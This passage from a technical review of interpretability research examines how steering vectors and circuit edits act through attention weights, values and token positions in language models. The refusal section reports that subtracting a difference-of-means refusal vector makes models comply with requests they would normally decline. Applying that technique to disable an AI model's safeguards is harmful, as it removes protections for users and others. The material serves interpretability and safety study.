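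span score = average over prompts of (sum of the scores of all token pairs between the two spans)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the spans and labeled the tokens. In one version, its input also marked each token that strongly affected the output, as measured by a gradient.

With the markers, the model put the first two digits of the starting year in one span and the last two in another, as human researchers had done. Without them, it put all four digits in one span, and small circuits then reproduced the full model's answers less well, although larger ones did better. Adding up scores within a span hides differences between its tokens, so the choice of spans can change which connections seem to matter.

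#### Smaller circuits

Haklay and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, using GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, with 500 prompts to find each circuit and 500 to evaluate it. They removed all connections outside the circuit and checked how often the circuit alone predicted the same token as the full model. On every task, position-aware circuits reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignored position. For completing a year in GPT-2 small, they needed orders of magnitude fewer connections. The best automatically chosen spans did about as well as those chosen by people.

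Circuits that distinguish positions are smaller partly because a circuit that ignores position must include a connection at every position or at none, even where the connection does nothing. The more useful result for tracing an edit is that so few of the possible connections between positions are enough, though these circuits, too, don't show that those connections are necessary.

### Cancellation across positions

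Ignoring position can also change which connections a method finds. If a connection scores +100 at one position and −100 at another, the scores sum to zero and the connection looks irrelevant. A connection with a small effect at every position can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. Haklay and colleagues measured both problems on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. When they prevented scores from cancelling, 17.1% of the connections in the top 1% changed, compared with 3.9% when they only changed the sample of prompts. When they ranked connections by their largest score at any position rather than the total size of their scores, 17.5% changed, compared with 3.6% for a new sample of prompts.

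*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the scores themselves cancel when added up over positions. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, for example by predicting D after A B C D … A B C. The researchers scored connections in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, in 15 runs per model with different sets of tokens. The summed signed scores kept 87 to 93% of the total absolute size, so 7 to 13% cancelled.

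The two figures measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable, even though this one looks milder than the 17.1%. A modest amount of cancellation can reorder a ranking if many connections have similar scores. The copying task also leaves little room for cancellation, because its two prompts differed at only five positions and the last of these held 64 to 74% of the total. Cancellation could be greater in a task that depends on words scattered through a long prompt.

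Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test whether circuits chosen position by position would work better. Other results in their paper are a reason to check gradient scores with real patches, whether or not each position is scored separately. They compared the connections with the highest gradient scores (from integrated gradients) with an equal number found by ACDC, a method that patches connections one by one and drops those with little effect. In the four larger models, the ACDC circuits kept 79 to 99% of the full model's accuracy, and the gradient circuits kept 2 to 15%. Choosing connections by their individual scores doesn't guarantee that they form complete routes, which may explain much of the gap.

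Testing positions separately can also miss effects. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patched attention outputs in prompts of 34 tokens. Patching layer 18 had no visible effect at any single position, but the layer stood out when all 34 positions were patched together. The paper attributes this to contributions that are each too small to notice but add up. A method that scores positions separately and keeps only the highest scores could discard such a layer.

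### Attribution graphs and frozen attention patterns

An attribution graph represents a model's computation on one prompt as a network of features, each at a particular position, with arrows showing how strongly one feature influences another. *Circuit Tracing*, the 2025 paper that introduced these graphs, first replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder approximates the MLPs using features, most of which are inactive on any given prompt.

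Influences can be added up along the routes only if they are linear, and attention is nonlinear. The method therefore freezes the attention patterns, keeping every attention weight at the value it had on the prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes freezing the normalisation factors and other nonlinear steps in the same way. With these steps frozen, doubling a feature's activation doubles its influence on every later feature.

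Freezing the attention patterns leaves only the value route. In the single-head example, an attribution graph would credit the edit with 0.5 instead of its total effect of 0.7. The graph includes relays, as long as each hop passes through values. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, notes the same limit: the graph shows where information flows through attention but not why the model attends there.

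Sometimes a model arrives at its answer mainly by choosing where to attend. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to say whether World War II ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The original graph has an arrow from the letter "B" in the question to the answer "B". The arrow is correct but doesn't explain why the model copied B instead of A or C.

#### Explaining the attention scores

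Kamath and colleagues add the missing part with query-key attribution. They write the hidden states at the reading position and at the position it reads as sums of features. Since the attention score is linear in each state, it splits into one term for each pair of features:

score = sum over all pairs of (strength of query feature × strength of key feature × match between them)

The match is the dot product of the two features' directions after the query and key matrices have transformed them. Other terms cover biases and whatever the features don't capture, so the sum of all the terms equals the original attention score. When an edit adds a feature at the source position, the terms containing that feature give its effect on the score. This effect is the start of the key route.

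For each arrow, they also compute how much each head contributes:

head's contribution = A · xₛ · xₜ · (fₜ · W_O W_V fₛ)

Here A is the head's attention weight between the two positions, xₛ and xₜ are the strengths of the two features, and fₛ and fₜ are their directions. The contributions show which heads matter for an arrow, and the feature pairs show why those heads attend where they do. In these graphs, influences that pass through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

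In the multiple-choice example, the important heads respond to a "correct answer" feature in the keys at the tokens of option B. The model's choice changed when the researchers weakened this feature at B and added it at another option. They couldn't fully trace how the model recognises 1945 as correct, because the features don't capture everything in the hidden states, and the parts they miss obscured the inputs from other tokens.

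A change in the query can also decide the answer. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The graph has strong arrows from "banana" in both cases, and the features there don't explain the difference. But one group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another group does when it doesn't. Kamath and colleagues weakened "yellow" and added "red" on the query side of these heads only. Attention to "banana" moved from the first group to the second, and the answer changed to "No". An edit to the colour word can therefore reverse the answer without changing anything at "banana", because it changes which heads attend to that position, and a graph with frozen attention can't show that change.

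Query-key attribution explains a position's attention score, but the position's attention weight also depends on the scores of all other positions. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, raising the second score to 3 cuts the first position's weight from 67% to 26%, although its own score and every term in that score are unchanged. Kamath and colleagues compute the terms, including negative ones, for all positions, but they have to look for such competition by hand.

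Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also tried to explain why each head attends where it does. Their method, ACC++, as Bayat Makou and colleagues describe it, splits each head's combined query and key matrix into pairs of matching directions and traces them in a single forward pass, without patching. On the "John and Mary" task, the circuits for individual prompts fell into recurring families, so an average over all prompts can describe a circuit that no single prompt uses.

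The number of heads and position pairs behind each arrow is another obstacle. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces both numbers by training a model further so that most of its attention connections have no effect. Accounting for 90% of the attribution along an arrow took 16.1 times fewer position pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in ordinary GPT-2. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution, compared with more than forty in GPT-2. But the extra training changes the routes, so a map of the sparse model may not be accurate for the original.

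## Whether steering travels through attention weights or values

An attribution graph with frozen attention patterns shows only the effects that travel through values, and how much it omits depends on the edit. For steering, researchers have measured the omitted part by keeping either the attention weights or the values as they were without steering, while the vector acts on everything else.

### Freezing weights or values during steering

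Cheng and colleagues studied refusal, a model's tendency to decline some requests, in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They computed a difference-of-means vector from harmful and harmless requests and added it in one layer at every position of the prompt and response. Adding the vector makes a model decline harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with requests it would normally decline. They tested steering in each direction on 100 prompts per model and measured how often the model complied.

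To freeze the attention weights, they ran the model twice for each new token. In the first pass, they processed the text so far without steering and saved the attention weights of every layer. In the second pass, they processed the same text with steering but used the saved weights, and took the next token from this pass. They froze the values in the same way.

Two other tests removed only the vector's direct contribution. One subtracted the vector, rescaled by the normalisation, from the input to every head's value matrix. The values could still reflect changes that steering caused in the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs, but not the vector itself. The other test subtracted the vector from the inputs to the MLPs.

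| Intervention | Loss, harmless requests | Loss, harmful requests | Mean loss | Share of the steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze attention weights | 6 | 11 | 8.83 | 10% |
| Freeze values | 67 | 61 | 64 | 72% |
| Remove the vector from value inputs | 46 | 48 | 47 | 53% |
| Remove the vector from MLP inputs | 46 | 44 | 45 | 51% |

The losses are in percentage points, averaged over the three models. The paper gives the first mean as a performance drop of 8.83%, but steering changed the compliance rate by 79 to 99 points rather than by 100, so the last column divides each loss by the change that steering made in the same test.

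Freezing the attention weights blocks the influence of changes in both queries and keys, in every layer. This reduces the steering effect by only a tenth, which is strong evidence that this kind of steering works mostly through other routes. The averages combine very different results from individual models, though. Removing the vector from the value inputs reduced the effect on harmless requests by 86 points in Llama but only 17 in Qwen.

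The shares sum to more than 100% because the tests overlap. In the worked example of a single head, the whole edit changes the output by +0.7. Freezing the weights leaves +0.5, a loss of 0.2, and freezing the values leaves −0.1, a loss of 0.8. Both losses include the joint effect of 0.3. An effect can also pass through a value and then an MLP, so that blocking either one removes it.

The frozen weights also still partly reflect steering through the text itself, because they come from an unsteered pass over a response that the steered model wrote. If steering makes the response open with an apology, for example, the unsteered model attends to that apology, and freezing the weights does not remove this effect.

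Cheng and colleagues also scored connections with integrated gradients, using steered and unsteered hidden states in place of two prompts. Of the 100 strongest connections in Gemma, none ended at a query or key, 16 ended at a value, 50 at an MLP and 34 at the output. The circuits that reproduced 85% of the steering effect in Llama and Qwen also included weaker connections, and over 40% of their connections ended at queries or keys. The freezing experiment suggests that the connections to queries and keys, even together, matter fairly little for refusal.

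### The steering value vector

Cheng and colleagues derive what a head adds to the residual stream as a direct result of steering. Besides rescaling each hidden state by its root-mean-square size (RMS), RMSNorm multiplies each entry by a learned weight. If γ is the list of these weights and ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry, the head's direct contribution at position i is

cᵢ · W_O W_V (γ ⊙ v)

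cᵢ = α × (sum of Aᵢⱼ / RMS(hⱼ + αv) over all j ≤ i)

They call W_O W_V (γ ⊙ v) the head's steering value vector. It is the same for every prompt and position, and attention affects only cᵢ, the factor that scales it.

When every position carries the vector, where a head attends hardly affects the size either. Suppose α is 1 and three steered states have RMS sizes of 2, 2 and 4. With attention weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, cᵢ is 0.44. If the weights shift to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, cᵢ rises only to 0.45. If only position 1 carried the vector, the same shift would raise cᵢ from 0.125 to 0.2, or 60%.

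Steering every position also makes the weights harder to change, because equal changes to all of a head's keys cancel in the softmax, as *DISCO* (2025) proves. A small loss from freezing the weights therefore partly results from steering every position, and an edit at a single position could depend on the weights much more.

Cheng and colleagues converted the steering value vectors into scores over the vocabulary, which gives some idea of what the heads write. In Gemma, one head's vector gave high scores to words for forbidding, whichever of three methods had produced the steering vector, even though one of those steering vectors had no interpretable top tokens of its own. The published examples are hand-picked from each head's top 20 tokens, and the full lists also contain code fragments and unrelated words. Removing the steering value vectors accounts for 73% of the loss from freezing the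 values, so most of the values' contribution comes directly from v. The rest comes from changes that build up in the layers after the edit.

### Vectors in the last two layers

An edit near the top of a model can affect the output through only a few routes, so those routes are easier to separate. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's performance on mathematics, one layer at a time, without changing the model's weights. They studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

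In Qwen, a vector added after the last layer mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Appending "To" to the unsteered model's prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain, so most of the vector's influence on the rest of the answer can pass through that one word.

A vector added one layer earlier passes through one more attention layer and MLP. Sinii and colleagues compared several places to add it:

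- In Qwen, adding the vector after the attention layer kept over half of its gain. Also adding it to any one head's queries or keys made little difference, but adding it to the values of one particular head recovered the rest.
- In Llama, adding it after the attention layer kept about 70% of the gain. No single query, key, value or whole head recovered the rest.

The Qwen result doesn't show that anything moved between positions, even though it looks like evidence for the value route. Every position carried the same vector, so the head added the same output wherever it attended (ignoring normalisation), and adding that output just before the MLP would have the same effect. A new vector trained to be added at that point reached 38.8% accuracy, matching the original. Sinii and colleagues conclude that in Qwen the vector acts through the MLP and directly on the logits, largely bypassing attention.

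The route that steering takes in Llama remains unresolved. In Llama too, a vector trained to enter after the attention layer worked as well as the original. Either the original bypasses attention or several heads together carry part of its effect. The retrained vector's success doesn't settle which, because it shows only that some vector can work without passing through attention. Adding the original vector to groups of heads, rather than to one head at a time, would be a better test.

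These results may not hold in the middle layers, where steering is usually applied. Sinii and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the change in each token's hidden state and the average change. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Qwen, it was at least 0.8 one layer after the edit but fell to about 0.3 for some vectors many layers later. At that point the tokens no longer carry the same edit, so the changes in their keys need not cancel. A vector added in an early layer therefore has more opportunity to alter attention weights than one added near the end.

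### Attention that moves away from the task

*Don't Lose Focus*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines steering that changes only the queries. It adds a vector r, with strength λ, to a head's query at each position:

qᵢ → qᵢ + λr

This changes the score of position j by λ r · kⱼ / √d. Since shared changes cancel, only differences between positions matter:

change in the score gap between j and l = λ r · (kⱼ − kₗ) / √d

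Attention weights stay the same only if r is orthogonal to the difference between every pair of keys. Otherwise, attention shifts towards the keys with the largest dot products with r. The paper calls this shift attention rerouting.

Rerouting can do a lot of damage because heads concentrate their attention on a few tokens. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. The paper calls these the focus tokens and the others the tail. If steering lowers the scores of all focus tokens by 1 relative to the tail, their share falls from 80% to about 60%. With a vector for power-seeking at λ = 4, the focus tokens lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31% of cases and at least 25 points in 10% of cases, where a case is one head at one generated token.

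The proposed remedy, key-orthogonal projection, removes only part of the steering vector r. The method runs 4,000 ordinary prompts through the model and collects the differences between the keys of focus tokens and those of tail tokens. It then removes the components of r along the main directions of these differences, in the 20% of heads most prone to rerouting. Attention can still move among focus tokens or among tail tokens.

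These are results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Steering | Truthfulness score | Science questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 66.3% | 75.2% |
| Queries only | 66.1 | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Queries only, with projection | 65.9 | 65.0% | 66.6% |
| Residual stream | 76.8 | 25.0% | 14.0% |

The first column shows the effect of a truthfulness vector, and the others average over four different vectors. The steering strengths were the ones that steered best, so weaker steering would do less harm. Gemma-9B-IT showed the same pattern.

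The errors fit the explanation. When a maths problem gave the cost of a pizza delivery as $15 and asked for the total with a tip, the steered model replied that the cost was missing. With the power-seeking vector at λ = 5, 11 of 100 answers wrongly claimed that information was missing, compared with 1 after projection and none without steering. A vector for a formatting style also cut accuracy at finding a fact in a 16,000-token text from 97.8% to 72.6%. With projection, accuracy fell only to 88.2%.

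Projection also weakens the vector, which would reduce harm by itself, so *Don't Lose Focus* tests whether direction matters apart from strength. With steering limited to the most susceptible heads, the part of the vector that projection keeps produced 88% of the truthfulness gain and 21% of the loss on other tasks. The part it removes produced 20% of the gain and 63% of the loss. When scaled up to the kept part's length, the removed part gave a similar truthfulness score (52.3, versus 53.5 for the kept part) but much lower accuracy on other tasks (28.2% versus 66.9%).

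### Wanted behaviour and side effects

The findings on refusal and on rerouting are compatible. The freezing experiment measured only the behaviour that the vector was meant to change. A residual-stream vector may produce that behaviour mainly through values while also changing the queries in a way that draws attention away from tokens that are important for other tasks.

This explanation is plausible but untested in these experiments. Steering the residual stream did the most damage in the table above, but it changes much more than the queries, so rerouting may not be the cause. Cheng and colleagues found that steering also made their models worse at predicting ordinary text. Gemma's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 12.8 to 17.6. They report this result for ordinary steering, but not for steering with frozen attention weights. Their set-up could test the explanation directly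 by giving the steered models maths and retrieval tasks with those weights frozen. If rerouting causes the damage, accuracy should recover while the change in refusal remains.

Even if it does, the division would not hold for every kind of steering. A vector added only to the queries can act only by changing attention weights, yet it also produced the wanted behaviour. *Don't Lose Focus* also tried to prevent nearly all rerouting, and removing directions that held just 20% of the variation in the keys was enough to eliminate most of the steering. With query steering, the benefit and the harm both travel through the weights, but they come from different shifts of attention.

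In some tasks, steering works almost entirely through the attention weights. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) studied looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. They gave the looped language model Ouro-2.6B a list of people passing a letter along and asked who held it after eight transfers. Steering the model with a trained linear map, applied to the hidden states between loops, raised correct answers from 0 to 251 out of 256. When they copied only the attention weights of 16 heads from the steered run into an unsteered one, the model got 248 right. It got none right when they copied only the values, or when they put unsteered attention weights into the steered run. In a small model trained to follow paths through graphs, the attention weights accounted for less of the effect. Copying them raised accuracy from 39% to 62%, while full steering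 reached nearly 100%.

The contrast with refusal makes sense because the model has to look up the right entry in a list to answer the letter question, so an edit that changes the answer has to change where the model attends. Refusal may need only the same added content at every position, which values can supply wherever a head attends. The linear map also changes each hidden state by a different amount, so the changes in the keys don't cancel as they do with a fixed vector.

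### The share that passes between positions

The 64-point loss from freezing values includes the effect of each position attending to itself, so it does not measure how much of the steering effect travels between positions. If a position gives 20% of its attention to itself and 80% to earlier positions, and steering changes every value by u, the head's output changes by u, with 0.2u from the position's own value and 0.8u from the others. Freezing all values removes both parts, and the loss would be the same if the position attended only to itself.

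The MLP test has the same problem. Removing the vector from an MLP's input changes the MLP's output at that position, and attention can then carry that change to later positions. The 45 points therefore mix effects within a position with effects that pass between positions.

To isolate the between-position share, a researcher could steer every position but let each one read unsteered values from earlier positions. Its own value would stay steered. With a prime for steered quantities, the head's output would be

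oᵢ = A′ᵢᵢ v′ᵢ + sum of A′ᵢⱼ vⱼ over all j < i

in every layer after the edit, with the unsteered values coming from a separate pass, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. The loss compared with full steering is then what values carry between positions. Replacing the earlier keys instead, and recomputing the weights, gives the loss from closing the key route. Replacing both leaves no route between positions for the edit, since each position then reads only unsteered states apart from its own. If the loss from replacing both differs from the sum of the two separate losses, the routes interact.

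All these runs have to use the same response text and be scored by the model's probabilities for that text. Otherwise, the edit could still reach later positions by changing the words the model generates. Scoring maths and retrieval answers in the same runs would show whether the side effects take the same routes as the wanted behaviour.

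## Steering a few positions or every position

The experiments on refusal and attention rerouting added the vector at every position, so each new token received it both directly and through attention to earlier tokens. Steering fewer positions makes the vector's effect depend more on attention. It also changes how strong the vector can be and how much else it disrupts.

### Fresh edits and earlier ones

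*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four common choices of where to add a steering vector: the whole prompt, the last prompt token, all generated tokens, and all tokens. A model predicts the first response token at the last prompt token, and each later one at the response token before it. If the vector is added at the predicting position, the residual stream carries it to the MLPs and the logits there without passing through attention. A vector added at an earlier position reaches the predicting position only through attention.

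| Edited positions | First response token | Later response tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | Fresh edit, plus the edited prompt tokens before it | Edited prompt only |
| Last prompt token | Fresh edit only | One edited prompt token only |
| Generated tokens | No effect | Fresh edit, plus any edited response tokens before it |
| All tokens | Fresh edit, plus the edited prompt tokens before it | Fresh edit, plus all edited tokens before it |

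In every row, later tokens also depend on the words that the model has already generated under steering.

If steering starts only at the generated tokens, it can't change the first one, because the model picks that token before the first edit. If only the prompt is steered, an edit can be applied while the model computes the first generated token, but none is applied while it computes later ones, however many prompt tokens carry the vector.

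Early methods steered different positions. Turner and colleagues added their vector to the first few tokens of the prompt, so its effect on the response depended on attention to those tokens. Panickssery and colleagues used an averaged vector, which gave less reason to expect one position to work best, and steered every position after the user's prompt.

### What remains when the edit stops

As long as the software keeps the KV cache, new tokens can attend to the edited positions' keys and values even after the researcher stops steering. If the software discards the cache and processes the same text again without the vector, it gets exactly the states of an unsteered model, because those depend only on the weights and the tokens. This removes the edit and its effects on the states at other positions, so the edit can influence later tokens only through any text it changed.

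The difference matters most for edits confined to the prompt, because rerunning the prompt without the edit erases its effect and no later edit replaces it. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that their prompt-only vectors work mainly by implicitly editing the KV cache. Anyone who reruns such a prompt has to apply the vector again at the same positions. Gao and colleagues by default add the vector to the chosen positions in every forward pass, so their results don't depend on whether the software keeps a cache. A chat service that drops its cache between messages would also need to reapply the vector each time it reruns the prompt.

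### How strong an edit each choice allows

Gao and colleagues also looked for the strength at which each choice stops being usable. They raised the multiple of a difference-of-means vector until most responses began to turn into nonsense:

| Edited positions | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| Generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

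Comparing positions at equal strength would therefore be misleading, because a strength of 20 is far above the limit for steering the whole prompt but well below the limit for steering the last token.

The number of edited positions doesn't explain the pattern. Steering all the generated tokens allowed the same maximum strength as steering a single prompt token, but steering the prompt as well as the generated tokens cut the limit from 50 or 80 to 3. A likely reason is that steered response tokens can still attend to an unaltered question, whereas adding the vector to the whole prompt dilutes the question. However, responses had at most 32 tokens, so there were few tokens over which errors could build up. The limit for generated tokens might be much lower with longer responses.

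### Vectors trained for a few prompt tokens

Most steering methods fix the direction of the vector first, then choose its strength by sampling hundreds of responses per vector. Bao and colleagues train the vector v and its strength α together. For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they have 72 instructions with responses that incorporate the concept. They adjust v and α to raise the probability that the model gives those responses when αv is added at the chosen positions.

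When a steering vector is added only at prompt positions, training can improve it only through its effect on the first response token and through later tokens' attention to the edited positions. Training therefore in effect optimises the vector to influence later positions through attention.

Joint training is unstable if one of the two quantities learns much faster than the other. In one step, the edit αv changes by

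(Δα)·v + α·(Δv) + (Δα)·(Δv)

Bao and colleagues require all three terms to stay at a constant size as the model's width n grows. This holds only if the product of the two learning rates stays constant. They let the learning rate of v shrink as 1/√n and that of α grow as √n, so a model four times as wide gets half the first rate and twice the second. On AxBench, a steering benchmark with scores from 0 to 2, every-token vectors trained with α fixed at 1 scored 0.07 in Gemma2-2B and 0.02 in Gemma2-9B. Training α jointly with v raised these scores to 0.74 and 0.82.

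#### Which prompt tokens to steer

AxBench rates how well a response includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one bad rating pulls it down sharply. Bao and colleagues trained vectors for different positions on ten concepts:

| Edited positions | Gemma2-9B: overall | Gemma2-9B: concept | Qwen2.5-32B: overall | Qwen2.5-32B: concept |
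|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.86 | 1.17 | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Whole prompt | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.88 | 1.58 |
| First four prompt tokens | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Last four prompt tokens | 0.77 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| First two and last two | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| First four and last four | 0.89 | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.30 |

Steering the whole prompt put the concept into responses most strongly, even more so than steering every token. Attention to the edited states can evidently be enough to carry a concept through a response. But the responses were worse in other ways, which fits the low limit on steering strength that Gao and colleagues found for whole prompts.

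Editing the last tokens conveyed the concept better than editing the first ones in all three models tested, at every number of tokens. If the number of relayed routes determined the result, editing the first tokens would have worked better. An edit at the end of the prompt has the advantage of acting directly on the first word of the response.

Small differences in this table mean little because each score is the best from a search over training settings, on ten concepts with ten instructions each. The prompts averaged only 13 to 21 tokens, so four tokens made up a fifth to a third of the prompt.

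In a larger test, with 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen, the four-token vectors scored higher than every-token vectors trained the same way. The overall scores were 0.76 against 0.74 in Gemma2-2B, 0.86 against 0.82 in Gemma2-9B, and 1.05 against 0.92 in Qwen. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher than both in Gemma2-9B, at 1.08.

#### The cost in mathematics

The choice of positions matters far more for abilities that the vector was never meant to change. Bao and colleagues steered the models towards 50 concepts while they solved grade-school maths problems from a shortened version of the GSM8K benchmark:

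| Method | Gemma2-9B: maths | Gemma2-9B: steering score | Qwen2.5-32B: maths | Qwen2.5-32B: steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93.0% | | 97.0% | |
| Request in the prompt | 88.6% | 1.33 | 93.4% | 1.47 |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 68.4% | 0.49 | 78.2% | 1.04 |
| Vector at every token | 8.6% | 0.64 | 6.6% | 0.75 |

In Gemma2-9B, the four-token vector also steered more weakly, which may explain part of its advantage. The evidence is clearer in Qwen, where the four-token vector had the higher steering score and still preserved far more of the model's ability. However, the steering score includes fluency, so every-token steering scores lower partly because it damages the text.

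On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, the two vectors lowered Gemma2-9B's accuracy by similar amounts, from 74.0% without steering to 55.4% with the four-token vector and 54.2% with the every-token vector. Every-token steering edits each generated token, and a maths solution has many of these while a multiple-choice answer has very few. This difference in length can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between the two vectors on the same questions was 17 points in Qwen. Attention rerouting may also contribute, since Bao and colleagues report that prompt-only vectors disturb attention patterns less.

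The maths prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, so the edited tokens competed with far more tokens for attention. Between the larger test and the maths problems, the four-token vector's score fell from 0.86 to 0.49 in Gemma2-9B but stayed at about 1.05 in Qwen. The every-token vector's score fell less in Gemma, from 0.82 to 0.64. Diluted attention to the edited tokens could explain the Gemma result, but an unrelated concept is also harder to fit into a maths solution.

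### Matching an added prompt token

An instruction in the prompt works much like a prompt-only edit, because later tokens attend to it and it doesn't need to be repeated. Zhu and Zhu prove that for a single attention head, editing one existing token can have exactly the same effect as adding a prompt token.

Take a head at some later position and write w for a token's unnormalised attention weight, the exponential of its score. Let t be the last prompt token, p the added token, and w₀ and μ the total weight and mean value of all other tokens. With the added token, the head's output is

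(w₀μ + w_t v_t + w_p v_p) / (w₀ + w_t + w_p)

To get the same output without p, token t has to stand in for both. It needs the combined weight, w_t + w_p, and the weighted average of the two values. One way to construct the edit takes two steps:

1. Move the hidden state of t towards that of p by the fraction w_p / (w_t + w_p). This gives t the right value.
2. Add a multiple of a direction z that the value matrix maps to zero, and choose the multiple so that the weight of t comes out right. This works if z changes the score, that is, if q · W_K z isn't zero.

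Suppose the other tokens have a total weight of 4 and a mean value of 1, token t has weight 1 and value 0, and the added token has weight 3 and value 4. The output with the added token is (4 + 0 + 12) / 8 = 2. The edit instead gives t a weight of 4 and a value of 3, which produces the same output, (4 + 12) / 8 = 2. The edit has to use the key route to change t's weight and the value route to change its value.

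However, the edit was built for one query. Suppose another reading position would give both t and p a weight of 1. The added token would then produce an output of 8 / 6, or 1.33. If the edit still raises the score of t by the same amount, the steered output stays at 2.

Zhu and Zhu show that the match still holds if the change in the query is at right angles to both the change that the edit makes to the key and the difference between the keys of p and t. In a head with 128-dimensional keys, the query can therefore vary in at least 126 dimensions. For other changes, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from the set of changes that meet this condition. Each further prompt token or steered token can add another constraint.

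They checked these predictions in OLMo 3 7B on 100 examples, with the normalisation and positional encoding that the proof leaves out. The error was very small when the query stayed within the predicted set and grew as the query moved away from it. The error also tended to grow with the number of prompt or steered tokens.

The theorem covers one head in one layer and assumes that all hidden states stay fixed apart from the edit. In a whole model, an added token changes the states of the tokens after it, and each head applies different matrices to the same edit. An edit that works for all heads at once may not exist, as Zhu and Zhu acknowledge, and the required edit depends on the prompt and the query. When they solved for an edit to match a safety instruction across all heads, it pointed partly in the same direction as an ordinary difference-of-means vector. That is some reason to try ordinary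 vectors on a single token, but it doesn't show that steering one token is equivalent to adding one word of instruction.

### Prefix Steering

Zhu and Zhu's method, Prefix Steering, applies an existing steering vector to a few consecutive positions, starting at the last prompt token. With a length of one, it edits only that token, while a length of five adds the first four generated tokens.

They tested it on two sizes each of Qwen3 and OLMo 3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Three tasks required safe, positive or polite responses. Two others required the final answer to a maths problem to be either in a LaTeX box or in plain text. For each model, task and steering method, they chose the layer and strength that gave the most control on 50 examples while keeping at least 80% of the model's normal score on a test of general ability.

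Steering only the first one or five tokens often kept much of the control of steering every token and preserved more of the model's ability. Steering five tokens generally gave more control than steering one, but reduced ability somewhat. Steering every token gave the strongest control in some cases. Gradually weakening the vector, or adjusting it with an adaptive rule, gave more control than steering a short prefix in several settings, but didn't consistently do better on both control and ability.

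The format tasks give the best evidence of how long an effect lasts, because the final answer comes after the whole solution, which was limited to 4,096 tokens. Short prefixes still influenced the answer's format. Refusals are less informative because a refusal can follow from its first word. In one example, a single edit at the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. These experiments don't show whether the cache or the generated text carried the influence on format.

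Steering did better than an instruction in the prompt on safety and plain-text answers, and prompting did well on the other three tasks. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box their answers, so the instruction to use plain text has to overcome that tendency.

These results seem to conflict with the finding by Bao and colleagues that vectors made for every token can't simply be moved to a few prompt tokens, but the experiments differed. Zhu and Zhu chose the strength anew for each length and steered towards broad behaviours that the models already had, while Bao and colleagues tried to insert arbitrary concepts into unrelated answers. Zhu and Zhu also tested ordinary vectors only at strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the typical length of a hidden state, so full steering could look worse than it is if its best strength lies between two of these.

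### One strong edit in place of many weak ones

If a single edit is to replace many, it has to be stronger. Zhu and Zhu derive how much stronger from the value route. Adding λr at a set of positions changes a head's output by λ times their total attention weight times W_V r, as long as the weights stay the same. Adding βr at one position changes it by β times that position's weight times W_V r. The two are equal when

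β* = λ × (attention on all steered positions) / (attention on the chosen position)

For five positions with equal attention and λ = 0.1, β* is 0.5. If the chosen position gets 1% of the attention and all five together get 25%, β* is 2.5.

The rule is exact if r doesn't change the attention scores. Otherwise, the error is bounded by a multiple of the change in score that r would cause. To test the rule, Zhu and Zhu compared one steered token with 128 steered tokens at λ = 0.1, again in OLMo 3 7B. Of the strengths they tried, β* gave the smallest average difference in attention output.

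The smallest difference can still be large, because normalisation limits how much one position can contribute. Suppose hidden states have length 1 and the vector is at right angles to them. After normalisation, an edit of strength 0.1 makes up 0.0995 of the state's length, so five such edits contribute 0.50 in total. One edit of strength 0.5 contributes nearly as much, 0.45. With 128 positions and equal attention, β* is 12.8. The 128 edits of strength 0.1 contribute 12.7 in total, but the single edit of strength 12.8 contributes just under 1, and a stronger edit could not contribute more than 1.

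The rule also doesn't give a single result for a whole response, because attention weights differ between heads and reading positions, and full steering adds a steered position with each new token. It also omits the edit applied at the reading position itself, which affects the MLPs and logits there without passing through attention. This omission could be large, since removing the vector from the MLP inputs reduced the steering effect by about half for refusal.

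Zhu and Zhu don't use β* to set the strength in their behavioural tests. Matching full steering too well might reproduce its damage along with its benefits.

### Strength that varies from token to token

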